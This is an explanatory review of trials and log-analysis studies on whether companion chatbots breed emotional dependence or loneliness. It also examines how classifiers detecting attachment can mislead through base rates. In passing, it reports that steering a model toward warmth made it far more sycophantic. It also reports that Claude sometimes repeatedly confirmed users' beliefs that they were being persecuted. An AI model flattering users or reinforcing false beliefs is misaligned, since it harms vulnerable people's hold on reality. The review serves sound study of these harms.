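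The revised paper does report a clear pattern in which people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever group they were in. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), which reports a separate trial, notes that these associations were small, with coefficients of 0.06 at most.

These findings are also only correlations, even though they come from a randomised trial. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided whether to stop after five minutes or carry on for half an hour. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to the chatbot for longer each night and finish the month lonelier, both because of the break-up. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start would not correct for this, because the break-up came later. Researchers would have to assign how long participants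 use the chatbot to measure the effect of heavy use.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Across all nine groups, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month. As Guingrich and Graziano note, such changes might have happened without a chatbot.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes between liking (the pleasure a person gets from something) and wanting (the drive to seek it out again). The two usually rise and fall together, but some people keep wanting a drug or a bet that they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots that seek a relationship with the user can have the same effect, so that people keep wanting to talk to them while enjoying it less.

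The researchers controlled the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding this vector to the open model Llama-3.1-70B made it warm and personal, so it expressed emotions and showed interest in the user's life. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five strengths, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the model's default) to +1 (warmest). A written instruction can also make a chatbot warm, but a user can undo it by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. In simulated tests, strongly steered models kept their manner when users made such requests.

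The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned half of them to discuss emotional and personal topics and half to debate UK policy. It gave half of the models a memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

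The table compares people who used one of the two warm models with those who used one of the two cold models. Participants gave all ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Likeable | +5.44 | Gap shrank |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) | Stable |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm models |
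| Separation distress | +6.04 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm models |
| Reliance | +2.71 | No clear difference in trend |
| Comfort in disclosing personal matters | +2.47 | No clear difference in trend |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 | Measured at the start and end only |

The warm models' advantage in engagement fell by 62% between the first session and the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues call this habituation, but slightly more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the cold models, which rose by 0.19 points per session while ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17.

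Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through separation distress, using a single weekly item: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This item covers distress at losing the system, which is one part of emotional dependence, but not difficulty stopping. Sadness at an ending is also milder than craving, and people can feel it without being dependent, as when a holiday ends. The average rating was below the midpoint of the scale, closer to disagreement than agreement.

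Still, the 6.04-point difference is good evidence of an effect, because participants were assigned to models at random. The exact cause is less certain, because steering the model towards relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6% over a slightly wider range of steering strengths than the trial used. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to flattery rather than warmth, and a developer who wanted to reduce it would need to know which one is responsible.

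Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth. Engagement, separation distress and interest in future companionship all peaked at a strength of +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because the warmest model's claims to have lived experiences put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model scored about +0.28, closer to the strength at which attachment peaked than to either extreme.

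People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The reliance measure combines wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its advice or information. People have more reason to do either after talking about their marriage than after talking about pensions policy, so the topic itself may explain part of the gap. Giving the model a memory had little effect on liking or attachment, although participants clearly noticed it.

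### Did almost a quarter of participants become dependent?

Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals whose liking and wanting had diverged. For each participant, they estimated a trend in liking from daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was, and a trend in wanting from four weekly ratings of separation distress. They sorted people into four profiles according to whether each trend went up or down. Wanting rose while liking fell for 23.0% of participants, a profile they call "dependency".

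The method behind this figure would place many people in the dependency profile even if nobody was becoming dependent. It counts any trend above zero as a rise and any trend below zero as a fall, however small. If each person's two trends were decided by separate coin flips, 25% of participants would fit the profile.

The trends were not quite coin flips, because wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. If the two trends had nothing to do with each other, the share with both would be 0.68 × 0.41, or 28%. The same calculation gives an expected share for each profile:

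| Liking | Wanting | Kirk and colleagues' label | Observed | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Aligned engagement | 45.2% | 40% |
| Down | Down | Aligned disengagement | 18.1% | 13% |
| Up | Down | Satiation | 13.8% | 19% |
| Down | Up | Dependency | 23.0% | 28% |

Liking and wanting moved in the same direction more often than chance would predict, and the dependency profile appeared less often. Some people with that profile may really have been developing a problem, but the 23.0% figure can't be used to estimate how many.

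The timing of the question makes the figure even harder to interpret. Separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when "finished this week" meant losing access to the AI rather than taking a break until Monday, as it had in the first three weeks. Someone who answers 30, 30, 30 and then 40 has an upward trend of 3 points a week, although their attachment may not have changed until the trial took the chatbot away. Participants were also losing a paid daily task that 93.2% of them said they enjoyed. The statistical model also pulls each person's trend towards the average trend. Since the average for wanting was upward, people with no clear trend of their own tended to be counted as wanting the AI more over time.

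The comparison between warm and cold models is more informative, because noise and the final-week effect should be similar in both groups. Kirk and colleagues estimate one extra person with the dependency profile for every 23 people who have a warm model rather than a cold one. That is roughly 25% of people with warm models and 21% with cold ones. The estimate rises to one extra case per 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model are compared with people who debated policy with a cold one.

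The figure of one in 23 is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to about one extra case per 11 people. The p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05.

It also repeats what the averages had already shown. Liking fell on average for warm models and rose for cold ones, so more people with warm models were bound to have a falling trend. If wanting rose for 68% of people in both groups regardless of liking, a 6-percentage-point gap in how many people had falling liking would produce the whole difference. Some people whose liking fell may have liked the chatbot very much at first and still liked it fairly well at the end. At the last session, people still found the warm models more engaging than the cold ones.

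Kirk and colleagues ran additional analyses that took the size of the trends into account, but the published 23.0% is based only on their direction. A more useful count would require a minimum change in both ratings, leave out the final week, and subtract the number of people who meet the rule when each person's weeks are randomly shuffled.

### What people do when they are free to stop

Because people may misreport their feelings, Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the AI's servers were about to shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to it and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent the extra time unpaid, and 44% chose to do so. Average separation distress was 65.6 among those who said goodbye and 35.9 among those who left, which suggests that the choice is related to attachment.

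Saying goodbye also partly reflects manners. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Since 44% of the month group said goodbye, this implies that around 28% of the single-session group did so, to a chatbot they had met less than an hour earlier. The team did not randomly assign people to the month or the single session, so longer use may not explain all of the difference.

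Goodbye rates also did not differ significantly between warm and cold models overall. People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm model, but fairly often to the coldest one too. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other models. Some may have hoped for a kind word and not received one. People may say goodbye out of attachment, politeness or curiosity, so the 44% should not be read as a rate of dependence.

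Guingrich and Graziano tested behaviour differently, by checking whether people kept using a chatbot after the researchers stopped paying them. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 22% of the Replika group had used the chatbot again after the trial, while 62% of the games group had kept playing.

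This is evidence against the idea that most people who try a companion chatbot become dependent on it. But dependence may affect only a few users, and six of the 65 people in the Replika group were still chatting a month later. The trial cannot show whether those six enjoyed it or felt unable to stop. The same is true of the 26 people who were still playing word games, and few people would call them dependent on the games. The participants had also not sought out a companion, unlike most people who download Replika.

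The results fit poorly with stated intentions in the UK trial, where people who had talked to a warm model for a month rated themselves more likely to seek AI companionship in future. However, moving a slider takes little effort, and Kirk and colleagues did not report whether anyone acted on the intention.

### Does talking to a chatbot make people lonelier?

Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing before and after the month. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Warm and cold models had the same effect on emotional health, to within 0.05 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly on social health. Warm models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

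Guingrich and Graziano also found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between people who chatted with Replika and people who played word games. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for social connection after one week and after two, at 1.95 and 1.94 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 and 1.49 in the games group. The difference had disappeared by the end of the study. The researchers interpret it as a desire to connect with other people, but the three items are about wanting company, support or someone to talk to "right now", and a person who wanted to talk to Replika could also agree with all three.

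In the same trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, usually for the better (correlation 0.52). But seeing the chatbot as humanlike was not significantly correlated with scores on the Social Health Scale, which asks people about their friendships and relationships without mentioning the chatbot. The perceived effect may exist mainly in people's opinion of the chatbot. Even among people who played word games, those who saw the games as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships (correlation 0.33).

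In a trial at the University of British Columbia, Li (2025), *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student chosen at random, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that texting Sam worked no better than journaling.

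*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam, the chatbot, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. The researchers suspect that caring for someone else is part of what makes people feel less lonely. Fellow students can also meet in person, for lunch for example, and a third of the students in the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end, whereas very few kept texting Sam. The comparison slightly favoured the human partners, because the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting.

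Two larger or more recent trials found harm. In one, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, reduced life satisfaction, and led people to eat more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to an AI generally found the conversations pleasant.

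In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with other people. They were still less lonely two weeks after they could use AI again. Most of them had used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, and without it they asked other people for help.

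| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Length | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people | Text or voice, and three kinds of conversation | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Five strengths of relationship-seeking | 4 weeks | No significant difference in social health |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people recruited online | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference |
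| Li | 296 first-year students | Chatbot, human partner or journal | 2 weeks | Lower with a human partner only |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | Daily personal AI conversations or life as usual | 4 weeks | Higher with AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 14 days or one day without AI | 2 weeks | Lower without AI |

### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Everyone in the trials by Fang's and Kirk's teams talked to an AI system. If any daily conversation with a chatbot makes people a little lonelier, all the groups would become lonelier and the trial would find no difference between them. The UK result means that a warm chatbot is no worse for wellbeing over a month than a cold one, which is compatible with the French finding that talking to a chatbot is worse than not talking to one.

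The French control group has its own weakness, since it had no daily task. Thinking about their problems every day for a month might make people feel worse, whether they discuss them with an AI, write them down or tell another person. Fréget and colleagues named this kind of rumination in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) as one way the conversations could do harm. A journal group like the one in the student trial would have tested for this. In that trial, students who used the chatbot were no lonelier by the end than students who kept a journal.

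Some trials may have found no effect because their samples were too small. With 155 people in two groups, Guingrich and Graziano had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, which is a large effect for 10 minutes of chatbot use a day. If the true effect were 0.1 standard deviations, their chance of detecting it would have been only about 10%. Fréget and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The null result in the smaller trial and the harm found in the larger one may therefore reflect the same small effect.

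The subject of the conversations may matter as well as the amount of time. In the UK, Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional matters for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The French participants also discussed personal matters, and their wellbeing fell. Fang and colleagues found no such effect of personal topics, but with about 327 people for each kind of conversation, they would probably have missed a difference this small. In a comparison that was not randomised, the UK participants who discussed emotional matters were no worse off than people who had only one session, while those who debated policy were better off. The UK result therefore does not show that emotional conversations did damage, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that these conversations took the place of something more beneficial.

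Results also depend on when researchers measure loneliness, since the same chatbot can show a benefit at the end of each chat but none on a monthly questionnaire. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which one 15-minute conversation with an empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. Participants who had such a conversation every day for a week reported similar benefits. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers question them right after a conversation. The students who texted Sam were in a less negative mood immediately afterwards, but they were no less lonely after two weeks.

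Changing the loneliness scale can reverse the apparent direction of cause. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, without assigning anyone to use a chatbot. On a single item about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, and the study did not find a significant effect in the other direction. The single item may respond faster to a bad few weeks, and the broad measure may be too stable to register a chatbot's effect. Guingrich and Graziano used a 20-item loneliness scale, and Fréget and colleagues used a three-item scale and a single question, so their results might differ even if their participants had felt the same.

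The samples also differ. First-semester students are surrounded by possible friends who are also looking for company, which makes a human partner unusually valuable to them. A housebound person has fewer alternatives for a chatbot to displace. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults reported less loneliness after using a chatbot. This would be weak evidence if the programme had no comparison group, but it is plausible that their results would differ from the students'.

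All these trials are short. In a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, 89 people used chatbots for social and emotional conversations every day and 60 used AI as they normally would. The daily users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. Attachment may not lead to dependence, or dependence may take longer than five weeks to develop.

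Researchers would find it hard to justify assigning people to months of heavy use to see who becomes dependent. They could instead recruit people who already talk to a companion chatbot every night and randomly assign some to a short, voluntary break, as Zhao and colleagues did with ordinary ChatGPT users. They would record participants' distress and sleep during the break, and how many logged on anyway. This would directly measure distress at losing the chatbot and difficulty stopping, for which a goodbye or a weekly sadness rating is only indirect evidence.

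## Can dependence be detected in conversations and usage logs?

Even the largest trials of chatbot use lasted about four weeks and relied mainly on self-reports. Companies that run chatbots have conversation transcripts and logs of when and for how long people used the product. If dependence leaves recognisable traces in these records, researchers could look for it among millions of users without questionnaires. Nobody can read that many conversations, so researchers use classifiers, programs that label each message or conversation automatically. The classifiers in the studies below are language models with written instructions.

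### From a codebook to a classifier

To build a classifier, researchers first write a codebook that defines each behaviour they want to find and lists what to leave out. Several people then label the same conversations independently, and the researchers measure how closely the labels match. If people cannot agree with each other, there is no standard for judging a model. The researchers then give a language model the same definitions and compare its labels with the human ones.

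For their Taxonomy of Relational Risks, Nguyen and colleagues drew 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance from 44 earlier papers, and 35 relational harms from another 69. The definitions of the behaviours describe things a user might write, not feelings. For example, "exclusivity claims" applies when a user describes the AI as more understanding than people, or as irreplaceable.

The conversations came from an earlier survey of 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, 130 of whom donated usable transcripts. The team removed 41 transcripts that were only role-play, which left 114 from 110 people. Three to five coders labelled each transcript message by message, then reviewed the combined labels and kept those that a majority supported.

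Simple percentages exaggerate how well coders agree about rare behaviours. Suppose two coders label 100 messages. Each finds dependence in 10 of them, but they choose the same message only five times. They still agree on 90% of the messages, mostly because both left the ordinary ones blank. The team corrected for this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

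The two coders disagree on 10% of messages. If each had picked 10% of messages at random, they would have disagreed on about 18%. Alpha is therefore a little under 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Nguyen and colleagues could calculate alpha for 36 of their 49 codes. The median was 0.76, and 34 of the 36 were at least 0.60, which is good agreement for such subtle judgements. The other 13 codes were all harms with no confirmed examples in the transcripts. Another eight harms had only one confirmed example each, too few to show that coders would agree about new cases.

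How well people agree can vary widely between labels in the same codebook. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), two people labelled 300 messages and 100 pairs of messages to check labels produced by GPT-4.1. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.62 across eight yes-or-no labels but was only 0.34 for whether a message contained an open-ended follow-up question. When people disagree this much about what a label means, a model's use of it is hard to interpret.

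### What the coders found

At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%), and observable harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). The table shows how often coders found each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Times coded | Transcripts | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of one's private life | 608 | 35 | 0.71 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.73 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.80 |
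| Relying on it for comfort or closeness | 178 | 16 | 0.79 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings or important decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.80 |
| Distress when it departs from its expected role | 42 | 8 | 0.74 |
| Emotions visibly shaped by its replies | 32 | 9 | 0.76 |
| Distress about losing it or about changes to it | 27 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 26 | 3 | 0.76 |
| Feeling hurt or rejected by it | 24 | 6 | 0.58 |
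| Describing it as uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Feeling less alone because of it | 7 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Having less need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0.66 |
| Returning to it despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |

The 63.2% is not the share of users who were overreliant. The most frequent code is plain disclosure, and the codebook's example is a user who says that their parents have been fighting and that it has been hard. People also say such things to friends, doctors and strangers. Disclosure and treating the AI as a companion together make up 62% of all labels. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm.

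The codes closest to emotional dependence give much lower figures. Users relied on the AI for comfort or closeness in 14% of transcripts. Distress about losing the AI appeared in two transcripts, and difficulty stopping in one.

A few people also account for most of the data. Coders found at least one overreliance behaviour in 1,243 of the 12,726 user messages (9.8%), but five transcripts supplied 60.7% of those 1,243 messages, and two of the five supplied 43%. The typical transcript with any overreliance behaviour had four such messages. Conclusions about how overreliance sounds in conversation therefore depend heavily on how a few people write.

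Most of the transcripts were also too short to show a habit forming. Of the original 130 donors, 63 had usable timestamps, and half of those had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less.

Coders applied harm labels 117 times, most often for negative emotions (37), dependency (19) and anger (14). Some of the labelled cases seem minor or even healthy. For example, one woman felt bad when a conversation made her realise she should not have made fun of her boyfriend's interests. The team discusses this as a case of negative emotion linked to the AI, but a friend who prompted the same regret would have been helping her.

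The coders found no confirmed example of isolation or social exclusion, the harms that would best fit the case of the man whose friends stopped inviting him. Some donors may still have become isolated without mentioning it to a chatbot.

The taxonomy's categories of behaviour and harm also overlap. Relying on the AI for comfort is classed as an overreliance behaviour, while relying on it excessively for support is classed as a harm called dependency. The two appeared together 11 times, but this is partly because their definitions are similar, so it is weak evidence that one leads to the other. The team does not claim that the behaviours caused the harms.

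### How well the detectors worked

For each of the 14 behaviours, Nguyen and colleagues asked three openly available models (Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7) whether a message contained it. The models also received up to five messages on either side as context.

The team compared the models' answers with the coders' labels. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really contain the behaviour. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of messages with the behaviour that the model flags. A combined score, F1, is high only when both are high:

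F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector passed if its F1 was at least 0.70 and the average of its F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers was at least 0.80. At least one detector passed for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The best F1 scores for these 12 ranged from 0.70 for treating the AI as a genuine companion to 1.00 for feeling less alone. No detector found any example of the two rarest behaviours, having less need for other people and returning despite trying to stop, which are among the most important signs of a problem.

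The passing scores are probably too high. The team tried 24 versions of each detector, with different models, examples and settings, and reported the best. It chose these using the same transcripts it tested them on, so some may have scored well by luck, especially for rare behaviours. For example, coders found only seven instances of feeling less alone, and one model got a perfect score on this behaviour while another found no instances.

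The behaviours were also far more common in the test than in the full set of transcripts. To compare detectors fairly, the team gave each one four messages without the behaviour for every message with it. In the full set, users relied on the AI for comfort in only 1.4% of their messages. With more ordinary messages to check, a detector has more chances to raise a false alarm.

The best detector for this behaviour had a precision of 79% and a recall of 78% in the test, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of messages without the behaviour. If it made mistakes at the same rates across all the transcripts, it would correctly flag about 138 messages and wrongly flag about 635, so its precision would fall to 18%.

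That estimate may be too low, because half of the negative messages in the test contained some other overreliance behaviour, which made them unusually easy to mistake for positives. If all the false alarms came from those messages, precision would be about 56%, still well below the test result. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their scores do not estimate precision in real use.

### Searching millions of conversations

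Companies have applied classifiers to much larger collections of conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, wrote 25 classifiers. Five covered broad themes, such as loneliness and possible dependence, and the other 20 covered specific cues, such as a user expressing affection or ChatGPT using a pet name.

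The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak to ChatGPT. It compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users triggered all the classifiers more often, and triggered some of them more than twice as often. But even most of the roughly 6,000 power users triggered most classifiers rarely or never. The emotional cues came mainly from the top tenth, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations.

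Over time, most power users' rates stayed flat or fell, while a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something in those users' lives caused the increase.

Among about 400 people with both survey responses and classifier results, those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This suggests that the labels reflect something about how people relate to ChatGPT, though not necessarily dependence.

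The classifiers also seem to respond strongly to topic. In the four-week trial that the two organisations ran together, participants told to discuss personal matters triggered the classifiers more often, yet the trial's revised analysis found no significant effect of topic on emotional dependence. If more users began asking about their marriages, a company could see its flag rate rise and easily mistake this for growing attachment.

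OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the best-known estimate of how common the problem is. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's definition is narrower than the one used for the 63.2% figure and covers signs such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI warned that the estimate could change materially as its methods improved.

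*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two other institutions, examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It mainly studied "disempowerment", in which a conversation leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not fit their own values. A small model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 7% from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

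The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was the potential to distort a user's view of reality. In some of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In a milder but more familiar pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a partner and sent its words unchanged. Some came back to say that they regretted it and that the message had not sounded like them.

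The study also rated attachment and dependency, which it treated as conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. Its detailed analysis covered 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment and 3,850 with moderate or severe dependency. If these were all the cases in the sample, the rates were about 0.28% and 0.26%.

Disempowerment was more common when attachment or dependency was higher, but one model produced all the ratings from the same transcripts. An emotional conversation might have led it to give high ratings on every scale.

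To check Claude Opus 4.5's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model matched this person exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". With only one human rater, the study also could not measure whether people agreed with each other.

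### Why the rates are so different

The published rates run from 0.03% to 63.2%, which is a factor of about 2,000.

| Source | Whose conversations | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 110 companion app users who donated transcripts | Transcripts with any of 14 behaviours | 63.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same | Transcripts with observable harm | 10.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same | User messages with any of 14 behaviours | 9.8% |
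| Sharma and colleagues | Claude users in one week | Conversations with moderate or severe attachment | About 0.28% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users | Weekly users with signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | The same | Messages with signs of heightened attachment | 0.03% |

Part of the gap comes from who the users are. Nguyen and colleagues studied users of companion apps, and those who donate their conversations to research may be more attached than most. About 40% of the conversations in the Claude sample were about software development. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. A company's overall rate of disempowerment potential could therefore fall just because more programmers signed up.

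Results also depend on whether messages are judged separately or as a whole conversation. If one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation, longer conversations are more likely to be flagged. For example, if a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a false flag is about 10% for a conversation of 10 messages and 63% for one of 100. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias in the version of their method that checks each message separately. For their main analysis of ChatGPT users, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

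The length of the counting period also affects how many users count as cases. A user who expresses distress only once in two months about losing the chatbot is a case in a study of the full transcripts, but appears in only one of eight weekly counts.

The definitions differ most clearly on disclosure. Nguyen and colleagues count telling a chatbot about a painful divorce as an overreliance behaviour. Sharma and colleagues instructed their classifier not to treat even very personal disclosure as attachment, and to focus on what happens when the AI is unavailable when assessing dependency. Their approach is closer to the usual meaning of dependence and is better for estimating how many people have a problem.

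But definitions cannot explain the whole gap. Even the 14% of donated transcripts in which users relied on the AI for comfort is about 90 times OpenAI's estimate for weekly users. Researchers would have to run the same classifier on both kinds of data to find out how much of the gap is due to the users themselves. This is feasible because the Claude study and the ChatGPT voice study both published their classifier instructions.

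### When most flags are wrong

A classifier can be accurate for most people and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's users are emotionally dependent on it, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of dependent users) and a specificity of 99% (it leaves 99% of other users unflagged). The table shows the result for a million users.

| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
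|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12% of the users the classifier flags are dependent. It flags 1.13% of all users, more than seven times the true rate of dependence. OpenAI illustrates the same problem with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

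The consequences depend on what a company does with the flags. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. At that scale, this classifier would wrongly flag about 8 million people a week. Gently suggesting that they take a break might be acceptable, but restricting their accounts would not be.

Researchers can correct the overall rate if they know how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake. The flagged share consists of true cases that the classifier catches and other users whom it flags wrongly:

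flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01134 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.15%. The correction recovers the right total, but the company still cannot tell which of the flagged users are dependent.

It also requires a very precise estimate of specificity. If the researchers estimated specificity at 98.9% instead of 99%, they would calculate a true rate of 0.04%, and if they estimated it at 99.1%, they would get 0.26%. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, they would need to check about 38,000 users who are not dependent. For comparison, the Claude study checked its ratings against a person's on 50 conversations.

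A small change in specificity can also hide a large change in dependence. If a safer chatbot halved the number of dependent users, the flagged share would fall only from 1.13% to 1.07%. If only the classifier's specificity changed, improving to 99.1%, the flagged share would fall more, from 1.13% to 1.03%. A company that compares the raw flagged share across chatbot versions could therefore report progress when users have only changed how they phrase things.

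OpenAI's 0.15% estimate must come from a more accurate process than the one in this example, because a classifier with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if nobody were dependent. If 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged, specificity must be at least about 99.85%. But OpenAI gave no error rates with its estimate, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the flagged users were dependent or how many dependent users the process missed.

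The company can check more cheaply by having people review a random sample of the flagged conversations. If 12% of them are true cases, it can multiply the flagged share by 0.12 to estimate how many cases it caught. It still has to estimate how many it missed, which is harder because only about one unflagged user in 6,600 in the example is dependent.

Human review also intrudes on users' privacy. The ChatGPT voice study and the Claude study reasonably avoided having people read the conversations they counted. Asking volunteers to donate their conversations for checking would reduce this problem, but volunteers may not write like other users.

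### What the records leave out

A transcript contains only what the user chose to write. A man whose friends have stopped inviting him out might never mention it, or might say that he enjoys the quiet evenings. A dependent user who opens the app at three every morning and feels sick when it fails to load may also have no reason to tell the chatbot.

Usage logs would show that someone visited at three in the morning, but not whether the person was dependent, working a night shift or feeding a baby. They also cover only one product, so a user who disappears from the logs may have recovered or moved to a different chatbot. In the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues could not follow people from one conversation to the next. They point out that someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. They therefore treat their counts of people actually disempowered by conversations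 as a lower limit.

Role-play causes both false positives and false negatives. A user who writes "I can't live without you" may be playing a character in a romance. Nguyen and colleagues had to remove purely role-played transcripts by hand. However, one of the 12 transcripts with observable harm centres on a fictional breakup between the user and a chatbot playing an ex-partner.

In one group of Claude conversations rated as severe attachment, users explicitly called the romance real in just over half of the cases. In the rest, it is unclear whether they meant it. The study's classifier for submission to the AI's authority also flagged some conversations because code comments contained phrases such as "my master". But some people may find it easier to express real feelings through a character, and a rule that excludes all role-play would miss them.

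Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining transcripts with usage patterns over time and users' own reports, especially for studying compulsive use and the loss of human company. Researchers could ask volunteers to share their records from every chatbot they use and to report each week how they slept and whom they saw. They could then test whether a classifier flags people before they start to lose sleep or cancel plans. This would be much better evidence that the classifier is useful than its agreement with human coders.

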